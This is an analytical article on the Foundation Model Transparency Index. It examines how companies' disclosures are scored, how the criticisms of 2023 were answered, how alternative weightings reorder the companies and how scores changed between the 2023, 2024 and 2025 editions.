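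The response round also makes the two kinds of report less distinct. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not write reports in 2025, but both responded to the ones the team had prepared, Anthropic extensively, and so had a chance to correct what the searchers had missed. Anthropic's score of 46, the highest in its group, is therefore not the result of a public search alone.

### The trial of an AI agent

If the team missed a lot of information, that would partly explain the low scores of the six companies whose reports it prepared. As a partial check in the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues built an automated agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 model and had it look for the same information about these companies. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches on the company's own sites and its pages on code- and model-sharing platforms, and it could extract the text of technical reports. The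 researchers then compared its findings with their own, added anything relevant to the reports, and did all the scoring themselves.

The agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company on average, and missed information the researchers had found on eight. Most of its additions were on downstream indicators.

| Average indicators per company | Agent found additional information | Agent missed information |
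|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Model | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Downstream | 8.7 | 2.7 |

Wan and colleagues attribute this pattern to where companies put the information. Policies and usage rules are spread across many web pages, which suits a program that can keep searching. Details about training are usually in one or two long technical documents that require close reading. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts still had to sort through its findings.

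The upstream result fits the view that the six companies had published little about their training. This is weak evidence, though, because the agent was poor at finding upstream information, so its search cannot guarantee that the researchers' search was complete. For Alibaba alone, the agent missed upstream information that the researchers had found on eight indicators.

Both searches also left out disclosures by third parties, such as the press, because the index measures what a company officially tells the public. This makes sense for a ranking of corporate transparency, but it means a company's score would not change if outside researchers worked out part of its method from its released model and made it public.

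### Whether anyone checks that the answers are true

When a company submits a report, two members of the index team independently compare each answer with the indicator's criteria and settle any disagreement. The company then responds, and the team revises the scores. Before publication, the company approves the final report on its own practices. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper describes anyone checking the answers against training logs, invoices or electricity bills. Bommasani and colleagues justified relying on companies by arguing that companies know their own models best and have a strong incentive to present their disclosures fully. That is a good reason to expect complete answers, but the answers still need checking because companies also have a strong incentive to look good.

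In a 2024 disclosure, Writer reported that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours. But running that many chips for 74 days comes to about 1.82 million chip-hours, twice the reported total.

Writer's stated total of 910,000 chip-hours is probably wrong, and its other figures may well be right. The company reported using 812 megawatt-hours of energy, which over 910,000 chip-hours would be nearly 900 watts per chip, but an A100 draws at most about 400 watts. Over 1.82 million chip-hours, the same energy works out to roughly 450 watts per chip, which is reasonable once cooling and other equipment are included. IBM's 2025 figures for chips, days and chip-hours are also inconsistent with each other.

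Neither case suggests dishonesty, and a spreadsheet error could explain Writer's figure. Anyone can spot these problems only because both companies disclosed several figures that should agree with one another. Detailed self-reporting therefore lets outsiders check whether the numbers are consistent even if the index team doesn't, but they can't check whether the run took place as described. Errors would be harder to catch if a company disclosed only one figure.

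IBM and Writer both scored 100% on Compute in 2025. The team judged all nine of each company's answers sufficient, though the 2025 rules sometimes allowed a company to name a supplier that held a missing figure instead of giving the figure itself. A perfect score does not mean that the numbers are accurate. An error of a factor of two may be tolerable to a regulator who wants a rough idea of the scale of a training run, but a newcomer who used Writer's 2024 total of chip-hours to decide how many chips to buy would have bought half of what it needed.

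A company can earn a perfect compute score and still be less open about other parts of training. Writer, for example, matched IBM's nine compute points but earned only two of the five for Data Properties.

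## How a disclosure earns or misses a point

Two members of the index team separately score each answer one or zero, whoever wrote it, and discuss any difference until they agree. In 2023, each scorer also recorded the source of the evidence and a short justification.

The scorers are fairly consistent, but they give a point to some answers with almost no practical content and deny it to some that an outsider could learn something useful from.

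### How often the scorers agree

In 2023 the two scorers gave the same score for 85.2% of the 1,000 company-indicator pairs. Agreement was 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when Wan and colleagues counted 138 disagreements in 1,300 pairs. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the 2023 disagreements generally arose because one scorer had overlooked something relevant or the two had interpreted the details of an indicator differently.

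These percentages make the scoring look better than it is, because two people guessing at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when scorers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Bommasani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. Given the observed agreement rate of 85.2%, this implies that scorers would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. A rough calculation for 2025, assuming that each scorer awarded about 41% of the points, gives a kappa of about 0.78.

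The sample answers that the team first gave companies in 2025 may have contributed to the improvement. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples, which makes them easy to check. Blank answers are even easier to check, because two scorers are unlikely to disagree about them. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the scored 2025 report on the Llama 4 models, 20 of the 34 upstream answers are blank.

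A high kappa means that another careful scorer would probably reach the same result, but it isn't evidence that the result measures knowledge. Two scorers would nearly always agree on whether a company had named its web crawler, though the name is useless to someone training a model. Even a patchy explanation of a company's reinforcement learning could save a newcomer months, but scorers might often disagree on whether it was clear enough. Scorers can also agree on a wrong score, as critics argued about some of the 2023 scores for BLOOMZ, an openly developed model.

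### Points for general statements

GPT-4 earned the 2023 points for both model stages and model objectives, even though OpenAI's technical report explicitly withheld the training method. The index team explained these scores in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the scored report from the next edition, which used the same indicators. For the stages, the team cited a passage in GPT-4's system card, a document mainly about safety, that covers pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and further steering with other models. For the objectives, the team gave the point because OpenAI had provided "some characterization of the purpose of different stages". It gave zeros for data size, computing and hardware, citing OpenAI's refusal to give details.

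Both points are correct under the rules, but other developers already knew about pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They learned that OpenAI had used these usual stages on GPT-4, but not how it collected the human judgments, how long it trained on them or what went wrong.

GPT-4 also earned a point for describing how OpenAI filtered harmful data, even though OpenAI had declined to describe how it built the dataset. OpenAI gave slightly more detail here, explaining that it had removed erotic text from the pretraining data with a word list and classifiers it had trained itself. Another team could try the same combination, but it would have to make its own list and decide how strict the classifiers should be.

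Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that their bar for awarding a point was low. When an answer seemed to deserve about half a point, they usually rounded up to a full point, and they gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

Some answers in 2025 passed just as easily. Writer earned the point for data acquisition methods by listing public internet data, licensed data and synthetic data, and saying that it did not train on customers' data. The team's justification in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* also includes data that people created or annotated, which is missing from Writer's answer to that question.

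Meta submitted much the same passage for four of the data indicators. In it, Meta gives the number of training tokens and says the data came from public sources, licensed sources and its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and conversations with its chatbot. The passage earned the points for acquisition methods, usage data and data size, but not the one for public datasets, because it names none. Under the notes on data size, companies should break the total down into text, images and so on. The team still accepted Meta's single figure of 22 trillion tokens for the mixed data behind Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models in its answer.

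### Points for saying that a figure is unavailable

Since 2025 a company can also earn certain points without having the information. Many developers rent their chips, so only the cloud provider may know how much electricity or water a training run consumed. Partly because of talks with companies, Wan and colleagues decided to award the point if a developer explains that it lacks the figure and names the party that holds it. They also generally award it if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly.

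The notes for five upstream indicators allow exceptions of this kind. A company can earn the points for energy, carbon and water by stating what information it lacks and why. It can earn the point for licensed data payments by stating that its contracts prohibit disclosure, and the point for the treatment of data workers by stating that it does not know. All five are among the ten indicators classified earlier as serving public purposes other than model building, so these exceptions do little to make a company look more open about technique than it is.

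Giving points for saying that another company holds a figure makes the score harder to interpret. Such an answer has some value for accountability, because a journalist who learns that a cloud provider holds the energy figure knows whom to ask next. But the public still does not have the figure. Google declined to report its energy, carbon and water figures, saying that the industry has no standard method for calculating them, and earned no points for them. AI21 Labs also earned none, after writing that its cloud providers had sustainability programs. It might have earned the points if it had written that those providers held the figures and had not shared them, but outsiders would still have known no more about how much energy its model took to train.

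A company can also earn a point by stating that it does not do something. IBM earned a point on usage data by saying that it does not train its Granite models on prompts from customers of its watsonx platform. This answer is complete, and customers have good reason to want it, but it contains nothing that a competitor could copy.

### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta earned seven of the 34 upstream points. Of its 27 zeros, 20 were for blank answers and seven were for answers the team judged insufficient. Five of the insufficient answers concerned compute, where Meta earned two of the nine points.

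| Compute indicator | What Meta disclosed | Point | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips | 0 | Not in FLOP |
| Compute including R&D | The same figure | 0 | Not in FLOP |
| Development duration | The same figure | 0 | No calendar time |
| Hardware | H100 chips with 80 GB of memory | 0 | Number and type of chips missing |
| Provider | Meta's own clusters | 1 | Sufficient |
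| Energy | 700 watts per chip, with the GPU-hours | 0 | Watts measure power, not energy |
| Carbon | 1,999 tons | 1 | Sufficient |
| Water | Nothing | 0 | No information |
| Internal allocation | Nothing | 0 | No information |

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and an outsider can convert it into FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Large runs typically achieve only 30 to 40% of that peak, a share known as utilization, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The calculation is therefore:

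7.38 × 10⁶ GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 to 0.4 ≈ 0.8 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result, roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, covers the pretraining of two models. Llama 4 Scout took 5.0 million of the GPU-hours and Llama 4 Maverick took 2.38 million, so Maverick's share is between 2.6 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meta published enough to check the first estimate with a second one. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter that the token passes through. In Maverick, each token uses 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. Multiplying 6 by 17 billion parameters and 22 trillion tokens gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the first estimate. The same method gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout, compared with 5.4 to 7.2 × 10²⁴ from its GPU-hours. Meta's GPU utilization may have been closer to 25%, or this method may leave out some of the computation.

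The two methods agree closely enough for planning a budget, so the missing point for the final run represents very little missing knowledge. The team did have grounds to refuse the point, because under the notes a company should report the figure to one significant digit and include every stage of training. Meta's figure covers only pretraining, and outsiders can't tell whether Maverick took 2 or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the team recorded only an objection to the unit, and the notes describe FLOP as the appropriate unit "most often", not always. The notes also allow estimates, so Meta could probably have answered that objection by doing the multiplication itself.

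Meta lost the point for computing including R&D because of the same objection. Its figure of 7.38 million GPU-hours leaves out experiments and Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model from which Meta distilled the other two, meaning that it trained them partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, about 17 times as many as Maverick, so every token of its training took roughly 17 times as much compute. A newcomer who budgeted 2.38 million GPU-hours to match Maverick would have no such model to distill from. This omission matters far more to a builder than the choice of unit, but the team does not mention it in its justification.

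It is also odd that Meta earned no point for energy but earned one for carbon, which it almost certainly calculated from the energy. Multiplying 7.38 million hours by 700 watts gives about 5,170 megawatt-hours. Dividing Meta's 1,999 tons of carbon by that energy gives 0.39 tons per megawatt-hour, close to the 0.375 that the team uses in its sample answer.

Outsiders can't work out the duration or the number of chips in the same way. The reported GPU-hours could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 1,000 chips running for ten months, which are very different engineering problems. The team's stated reason for the hardware score is partly wrong, because Meta did name the type of chip, but under the notes, leaving out the number of chips is enough for a zero.

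Meta's other answers show how much the meaning of a zero can vary. For code access, Meta linked to its public Llama repository. The link earned the point for a detailed architecture but not the one for code, because the repository contains no training code. That zero reflects a real gap in what an outside team can obtain. Meta also scored zero for the speed of the finished model, after replying that anyone could measure it because the parameters are public. Outsiders with the hardware to run the test lose almost nothing from that omission.

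Such cases also occurred in 2023. No company earned the point for compute usage that year, although Bommasani and colleagues noted that several had published enough for an outsider to estimate it or work out an upper limit.

### The stricter rules of 2025

Wan and colleagues concluded that earlier editions had rewarded some useless disclosures, such as the statement that a language model can generate text. A company used to earn the capabilities point by clearly describing several abilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it "specifically optimized for" during post-training, and seven of the 13 companies did.

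This change makes the point somewhat more useful to a builder, who learns which abilities the company deliberately worked on, but not how. Meta earned the point by stating that its models were optimized for abilities such as coding, multilingual tasks, understanding images and calling other software tools. Most developers of general-purpose models could write a similar list, and Meta did not specify in its answer which of these abilities it worked on in post-training.

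The team also tightened its definition of a reproducible evaluation, which now requires a company to release open-source code and the prompts it used so that others can rerun its tests. Five of the ten companies earned the point for reproducible capability tests in 2023, including OpenAI for GPT-4. In 2025 only AI21 Labs and IBM did, and only IBM earned the equivalent point for risks. Of the three changes discussed here, this one requires companies to release the most usable material. A team building its own model can use the code and prompts to run the same tests, compare results, and check whether each experiment has helped, though this material doesn't show how to improve the model.

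The rule on data sources became narrower and, in one respect, easier to meet. In 2023 a company had to break down all its data by source, and only the entry for BLOOMZ earned the point. Wan and colleagues limited the rule to five sources of each kind because companies had disclosed nothing on some topics. They were also lenient about how companies ranked their sources.

A list of five datasets is more useful to a builder than no list at all. But a dataset's size is a poor guide to its importance. A small collection of worked mathematics problems may improve a model's reasoning more than a web crawl thousands of times larger, so a company can earn the points for its largest sources without naming the small ones that made the most difference.

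### Why there are no half points

Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons for scoring every indicator as a one or a zero. Scorers could concentrate on a single threshold, a narrow criterion left less room for personal judgment, and simple indicators were less likely to overlap. To limit the information lost, the researchers split complicated topics into several indicators. They acknowledged that the scores still don't show how far above or below the threshold a company's disclosure falls.

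Four of the same researchers had used a more complex scale earlier in 2023, when they assessed developers against the draft EU AI Act. The index could use a simple version that gives half a point for a relevant but insufficient answer. Meta's compute score would rise from 2 to 4.5 out of 9, while companies that disclosed nothing would stay at zero. Meta's higher score would better reflect what outsiders can learn about Llama 4's training budget.

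If the index gave half points, scorers would have to decide what counts as half an answer, so they would probably disagree more often, and companies would have more to contest. A company could also collect half points with vague answers, and Bommasani and colleagues already worried that companies would game the index by adding minor details on easy indicators. But under the present rule, a company earns no extra points for going beyond the threshold. A list of training stages with one line on each can earn the same two points as a long technical account such as DeepSeek's paper on R1.

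Half points would still measure how completely a company answered, not how much another team could do with the answer. A scale of usefulness would need separate steps for each indicator. For code, a company might earn one point for releasing what others need to run the model, two for a working training program, and three for the exact program and settings used in its final run. Meta would earn one point for Llama 4. IBM would earn at least two, and a third only if its public version matched the code it used.

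## How equal weights shape the total score

A company earns one point for releasing its training code, which only IBM did in 2025, and one point for keeping a change log, a public list of updates to its model, which all 13 companies did. The index team adds up the points without giving any of them extra weight:

total = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

Each x stands for one indicator and is either 1 or 0. Grouping the indicators by subdomain gives the same total in a more useful form:

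total = sum, over all subdomains, of (number of indicators × share of them the company earned)

A subdomain's weight is the number of indicators it contains. In 2025, Data Acquisition has 12, Compute has 9 and Methods has 3. The downstream domain has 36, so disclosing policies on matters such as use and monitoring can add twelve times as much to a company's score as disclosing the training stages, objectives and code covered by Methods. If the team splits one indicator into two, the weight of that topic doubles, even if nobody meant to make it more important.

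By the classification given earlier, only 13 of the 100 indicators are mainly about how to build a model. A company that earned only those 13 points would have finished last in 2025, one point behind xAI and Midjourney, while one that missed only those 13 would have scored 87 and come second.

The number of questions on a topic limits how many points it can contribute, but its effect on the ranking also depends on how much companies' scores differ. A point doesn't affect the ranking if every company earns it, like the one for the change log, or if none does, like the one for reporting how far the training data overlap with the test questions. Scores vary most in the upstream domain, where Wan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 9.9 points, compared with 8.8 for the downstream domain and 6.2 for the model domain. Much of the upstream variation comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

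In their 2023 paper, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that section 9.2, on limitations and risks, would discuss the shortcomings of their choices about inclusion, weighting and scoring. The section covers binary scoring, the low bar for points and the risk that companies will game the index, among other problems, but not weighting.

Equal weights are still a reasonable choice for a public ranking. With unequal weights, the team would have to decide how much disclosing water use should count relative to releasing code, and every company would have an interest in that decision. The team also publishes its score for each indicator, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

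### The criticism of October 2023

The month the index launched, Lambert (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the scores reflected the team's choice of questions more than the underlying facts. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the critique with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, has a later version with several corrections on its blog. In both versions, the critics complain that some common elements of machine-learning research come up in one question and others in six or seven.

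Their broadest claim is that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They counted more than ten indicators that make no sense for a research model released under a permissive license. Developers of such a model can't see what people do with it after downloading it, so they can't report how many people it affects or which industries use it.

The 2023 scores partly support this claim. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 and Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, scored 47, even though Stability AI had released its model's parameters and training data and earned 16 upstream points to OpenAI's seven. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI made up the difference mostly in the model domain, especially on evaluations and risks. The critics object to many of those points too, because they think that writing at length about possible harms does not make a company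 more transparent. But the three developers of open models scored slightly higher than the closed developers even on downstream indicators, averaging 49% of the points compared with 43%.

The 2025 results mostly contradict the critics' additional claim that the index is largely a "pay-to-win game" that would favor large companies with enough staff to write documentation for every question. Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google, Amazon and Meta, which are far larger, each scored 41 or less. The claim has some support in the downstream domain. Wan and colleagues found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did slightly better downstream than the other eight companies, though considerably worse upstream. The researchers suggest that these five companies often use their greater resources to write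 policies.

The version published by EleutherAI makes the narrower claim that releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) and its data earns only three of the 100 points. This matches the 2023 list of indicators, which gives one point for full access to the model and two for access to the data. The index team replied that open weights help a developer earn six points, including those for a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six.

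A developer therefore directly gains three points that it can't get another way. The full effect is larger, because developers who release their models and data also tend to describe them. In 2023, the open developers earned 53% of the upstream points and the closed ones earned 9%. But the critics estimated that a project focused on releasing its data, model and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30.

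They also objected that the team sometimes counted the same thing twice by asking nested questions, where one answer largely depends on another. One 2023 indicator covered whether outsiders could query the training data, and another covered whether they had direct access to it. Bommasani and colleagues gave BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 both points and the other eight models neither, so in practice the second indicator only doubled the weight of the first.

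However, nested questions can partly make up for yes-or-no scoring. A pair of them works as a scale from zero to two, as long as some companies score one. The critics object that the team never discussed how this choice affected the weights, and section 9.2 contains no answer to that objection.

### What BLOOMZ should have scored

BLOOMZ is a multilingual language model that BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, made by fine-tuning its earlier model BLOOM. The index team treated it as the flagship model of Hugging Face, the company that started and led the collaboration. It scored 53 in 2023, one point behind Meta's Llama 2. Lambert's rescoring originally gave it 87, which was later corrected to 85.

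The critics had a stake in the result. They state that they worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that took part in it. Two members of the index team, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, had ties to the same collaboration. Their paper discloses that both had worked on BLOOM.

Some of the disputed points concern information that the critics say the team overlooked. For instance, BLOOMZ got a zero on the indicator for naming the owner of its computing hardware, although EleutherAI says the BLOOMZ paper contains this information. Other disputed points concern the BLOOMZ license, which restricts what people may do with the model. The critics argue that these restrictions should have satisfied several indicators on permitted users and behavior. They say the team wrongly withheld at least seven points for reasons of this kind.

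Bommasani and colleagues gave BLOOMZ some of its zeros because documentation for BLOOM does not automatically cover BLOOMZ. Researchers had studied BLOOM's environmental impact in detail, but nobody had disclosed the additional impact of fine-tuning it into BLOOMZ. Hugging Face had taken steps to describe the people behind BLOOM's training data, but not those behind the data added for BLOOMZ. This reasoning is sound where the fine-tuning changed the answer. But BLOOMZ got most of its abilities from BLOOM, so a team trying to build something similar would learn a great deal from BLOOM's documentation.

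Most of the dispute over BLOOMZ's score has little to do with training. BLOOMZ earned 21 of the 32 upstream points in 2023, and even if it deserved the other 11, its total would rise only from 53 to 64. At least 21 points of the 32-point gap between the index's total of 53 and the critics' 85 must therefore come from the model and downstream domains, where BLOOMZ had earned none of the seven points for risks, none of the five for mitigations and one of the five for usage policy. Its upstream score was already the highest of any company, five points above Stability AI's, so the index team and its critics would both have ranked BLOOMZ first for openness about how it was made.

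The critics also made mistakes. Lambert originally wrote that the index did not reward open weights and that BLOOMZ had lost the points for its data workers' wages and locations. The index did have a point for weights, and BLOOMZ had earned both labor points. In the version on the EleutherAI blog, the critics express regret for the error about weights and leave out the passage about BLOOMZ's labor scores. In both versions, they also complain that the index team did not report how much scores changed after companies objected, but the 2023 paper gives the average change.

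The critics said that BLOOMZ missed seven of ten points on user data, even though nobody was collecting data from its users. The index team told them it would award points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything someone might later accuse them of.

In 2024, developers began to write their own reports and could easily add such statements. StarCoder, a programming model from another open collaboration, led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, got the top score that year, 85. An open research project could therefore do very well on the original 100 questions if somebody took the time to answer each one.

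### How the questions changed afterwards

Wan and colleagues thank Lambert, Ben Brooks and Stephen Casper for reviewing the 2025 indicators. Several of the changes match the 2023 criticism, though the team doesn't say which ones the reviewers asked for, and reviewing the indicators doesn't mean endorsing them. The team replaced the two questions about access to data with one. It also merged the three subdomains on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, cutting their 12 indicators to five. It dropped the question about government inquiries, which the critics had called unfair to developers that had received none. The critics had also complained that developers who rent computing may not know how much energy they used, and the 2025 exceptions for unavailable figures address this.

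The index retains other features that the critics disliked. Open weights still earn one point directly. Outside access to the data, a description of the data good enough to replicate them, and code also earn one point each, so a developer that released everything would gain four points directly.

Some of the new questions also build on each other, such as the three on data processing. A company that won't name its processing methods can hardly explain them, so it loses three points for one decision not to disclose. Similarly, energy, carbon and water make up a third of the Compute subdomain, although IBM derived all three figures from its chip-hours.

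### A ranking based on data, compute and model information

Readers interested only in how companies build their models can ignore most of the index. Wan and colleagues publish each company's results for the four relevant subdomains, which have 30 indicators in total: Data Acquisition, Data Properties, Compute and Model Information. The results are rounded percentages, but each matches only one whole number of points. For example, AI21 Labs' 92% for Data Acquisition must be 11 of 12 points. Averages calculated from these points also match the published averages of 31%, 15%, 26% and 38%.

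The table compares the ranking on these 30 points with the official one. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Company | Official total (100) | Official rank | Data Acquisition (12) | Data Properties (5) | Compute (9) | Model Information (4) | Sum (30) | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 30 | 1 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
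| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10= |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4= |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4= |
| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Mistral | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12= |
| Midjourney | 14 | 12= | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12= |
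| xAI | 14 | 12= | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10= |

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs stay in the top three under different weights because they disclosed more than the others in most areas. The companies at the bottom barely move either, because they disclosed little in any area.

The order changes in the middle of the official ranking, where Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI hold places four to seven, followed by DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. On the 30 points, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all rank above the other four. The rank correlation between the two lists (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse) is 0.73 across all 13 companies, but −0.56 among these seven.

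DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models' weights, and the other four companies do not. The closed companies lead the official ranking largely because of the downstream domain. In the six downstream subdomains for which Wan and colleagues publish company results, the four closed companies earned between 17 and 23 of 33 points, and the three open ones earned between 6 and 12. Bommasani and colleagues note in their summary of the 2025 results that Alibaba and DeepSeek scored poorly despite releasing open-weight models. This fairly describes their totals, but on the 30 points considered here, DeepSeek ties for fourth place and Alibaba comes sixth.

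The new order in the middle depends partly on Model Information, where each of the three open companies earned three of the four points. Without that subdomain, Google would move back ahead of Alibaba, by five points to four, but DeepSeek and Meta, with seven each, would still lead all four closed companies. The three open companies also stay ahead if the four subdomains are weighted equally, regardless of how many questions each contains. The differences further down are too small to mean much. xAI and OpenAI tie with one point each, and xAI earned its point for saying that it trains on its own computers.

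The 30 points are also a poor measure of practical training knowledge. They include all ten indicators classified earlier as serving other public purposes, such as carbon emissions and workers' pay. They leave out six of the 13 indicators that would most help a builder, because Wan and colleagues don't give company results for the small subdomains on data processing and methods. Adding these six would not give Anthropic or Meta more points, since neither earned any upstream points outside the three subdomains in the table. It could break the tie between Meta and DeepSeek, but only in DeepSeek's favor.

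Even the companies that rise in the new ranking disclosed little. DeepSeek and Meta each earned a third of the 30 points, and the average company earned 28%. Changing the weights corrects the impression that Anthropic, with a total score of 46, published more about building its model than DeepSeek did with 32, but DeepSeek's published training recipe is still incomplete.

### When points in one area make up for gaps in another

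OpenAI's official total is three points higher than DeepSeek's, although OpenAI earned one of the 30 points in the table and DeepSeek earned ten. This can happen because all points count equally, so a point for a usage policy fully makes up for a missing point for data. Specialists in composite indices call this problem compensability, and it is a standard topic in their field. Bommasani and colleagues cite two of the field's main references, a 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission and a 2019 review by Greco and co-authors, when they warn that indexes can be reductive and overly subjective.

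A geometric mean reduces the problem because a very low share of points in one domain lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average. For three domains, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Anthropic and Meta are useful to compare because Anthropic's results are very uneven and Meta's are less so.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 3 (9%) | 7 (21%) |
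| Model (30) | 17 (57%) | 12 (40%) |
| Downstream (36) | 26 (72%) | 12 (33%) |
| Official total | 46 | 31 |
| Ordinary average of the three shares | 45.9% | 31.3% |
| Geometric mean of the three shares | 33.1% | 30.2% |

The ordinary average of the three domain scores is almost the same as the official total because the domains are of similar size. With a geometric mean, Anthropic's lead shrinks from about 15 points to three, because its 26 downstream points no longer make up for nearly all of what it left out about data and compute.

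A geometric mean would be awkward for this index, however, because a zero in any one area makes the whole result zero, and zeros are common when some topics have only a few yes-or-no questions. Mistral and Midjourney would score zero overall for having no upstream points, despite their other disclosures. If the team applied the method to the four subdomains in the earlier table, eight of the 13 companies would get zero. AI21 Labs would be one of them, despite earning 11 of the 12 points for Data Acquisition, because it earned none for Data Properties. The United Nations' Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010, but its scales start low enough that countries don't score zero.

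The better method also depends on the score's purpose. A good usage policy tells a worker nothing about how a company treats its data laborers, so there is a strong case against letting one area offset another when the score is used for accountability. The case is at least as strong for someone trying to follow one company's training recipe, because training code is of little use without suitable data, and knowing how much compute the company used doesn't help anyone choose the code or the data.

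But neither formula suits a team that only wants to build a comparable model, because the team could take an architecture from DeepSeek and a data recipe and training code from IBM.

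## Comparing scores across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, which Stanford HAI presented as a decline in transparency. The drop doesn't by itself show that companies are withholding practical training knowledge they used to publish, because in 2025 the index team changed most of its questions, scored a different set of companies and wrote some of the reports itself. Among the companies that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025, the average barely fell. Several of the best-known developers did disclose less about training, which is much clearer from their individual answers than from the average.

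### What changed between editions

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | All 100 unchanged | 9 unchanged, 36 derived from old ones, 55 new |
| Companies | 8 in both editions, 6 added, 2 dropped | 9 in both editions, 4 added, 5 dropped |
| Who prepared the reports | The index team in 2023, the companies in 2024 | The companies in 2024; 7 companies and the team (for 6 others) in 2025 |
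| Flagship models | 3 of the 8 companies kept the same one | All 9 companies had a new one |

Wan and colleagues derived the 36 indicators by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and they made several of them stricter. A company could therefore lose a point without becoming more secretive. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI earned a point for saying it had filtered harmful text out of GPT-4's training data with a word list and classifiers. It gave about as much detail for its 2025 flagship, o3, naming a moderation tool and safety classifiers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this answer no point, because the new indicator covers all data processing and OpenAI had described only part of it.

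The 2023 and 2024 editions are the most directly comparable. In both, Bommasani and colleagues scored AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same models (Jurassic-2, Llama 2 and GPT-4), using the same indicators and pass rules. AI21's score rose by 50 points, Meta's by six and OpenAI's by one. The main change in 2024 was that companies wrote their own reports and could add unpublished facts, which raised scores by about 14 points on average that year. AI21's result shows how much a company can raise its score by answering the questions about a model it has already built.

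### The same companies in different years

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

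The averages below come from these scores. Each row after the first removes one or more of the differences between editions.

| Companies included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| The nine in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| The six in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

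The average score fell by 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but by only six points for the nine companies in both. The other 11 points come from the change of companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. These low scores may be a good reason to worry about the four new companies, but they aren't evidence of a decline, because the index had never scored those companies before.

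Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average fall shrinks to two points, because IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, made large gains totalling 47 points, while the other five companies lost 60 between them. Of the nine companies, all except IBM and Writer scored lower in 2025, some only slightly. The median of the nine fell from 55 to 41, much more than the average did.

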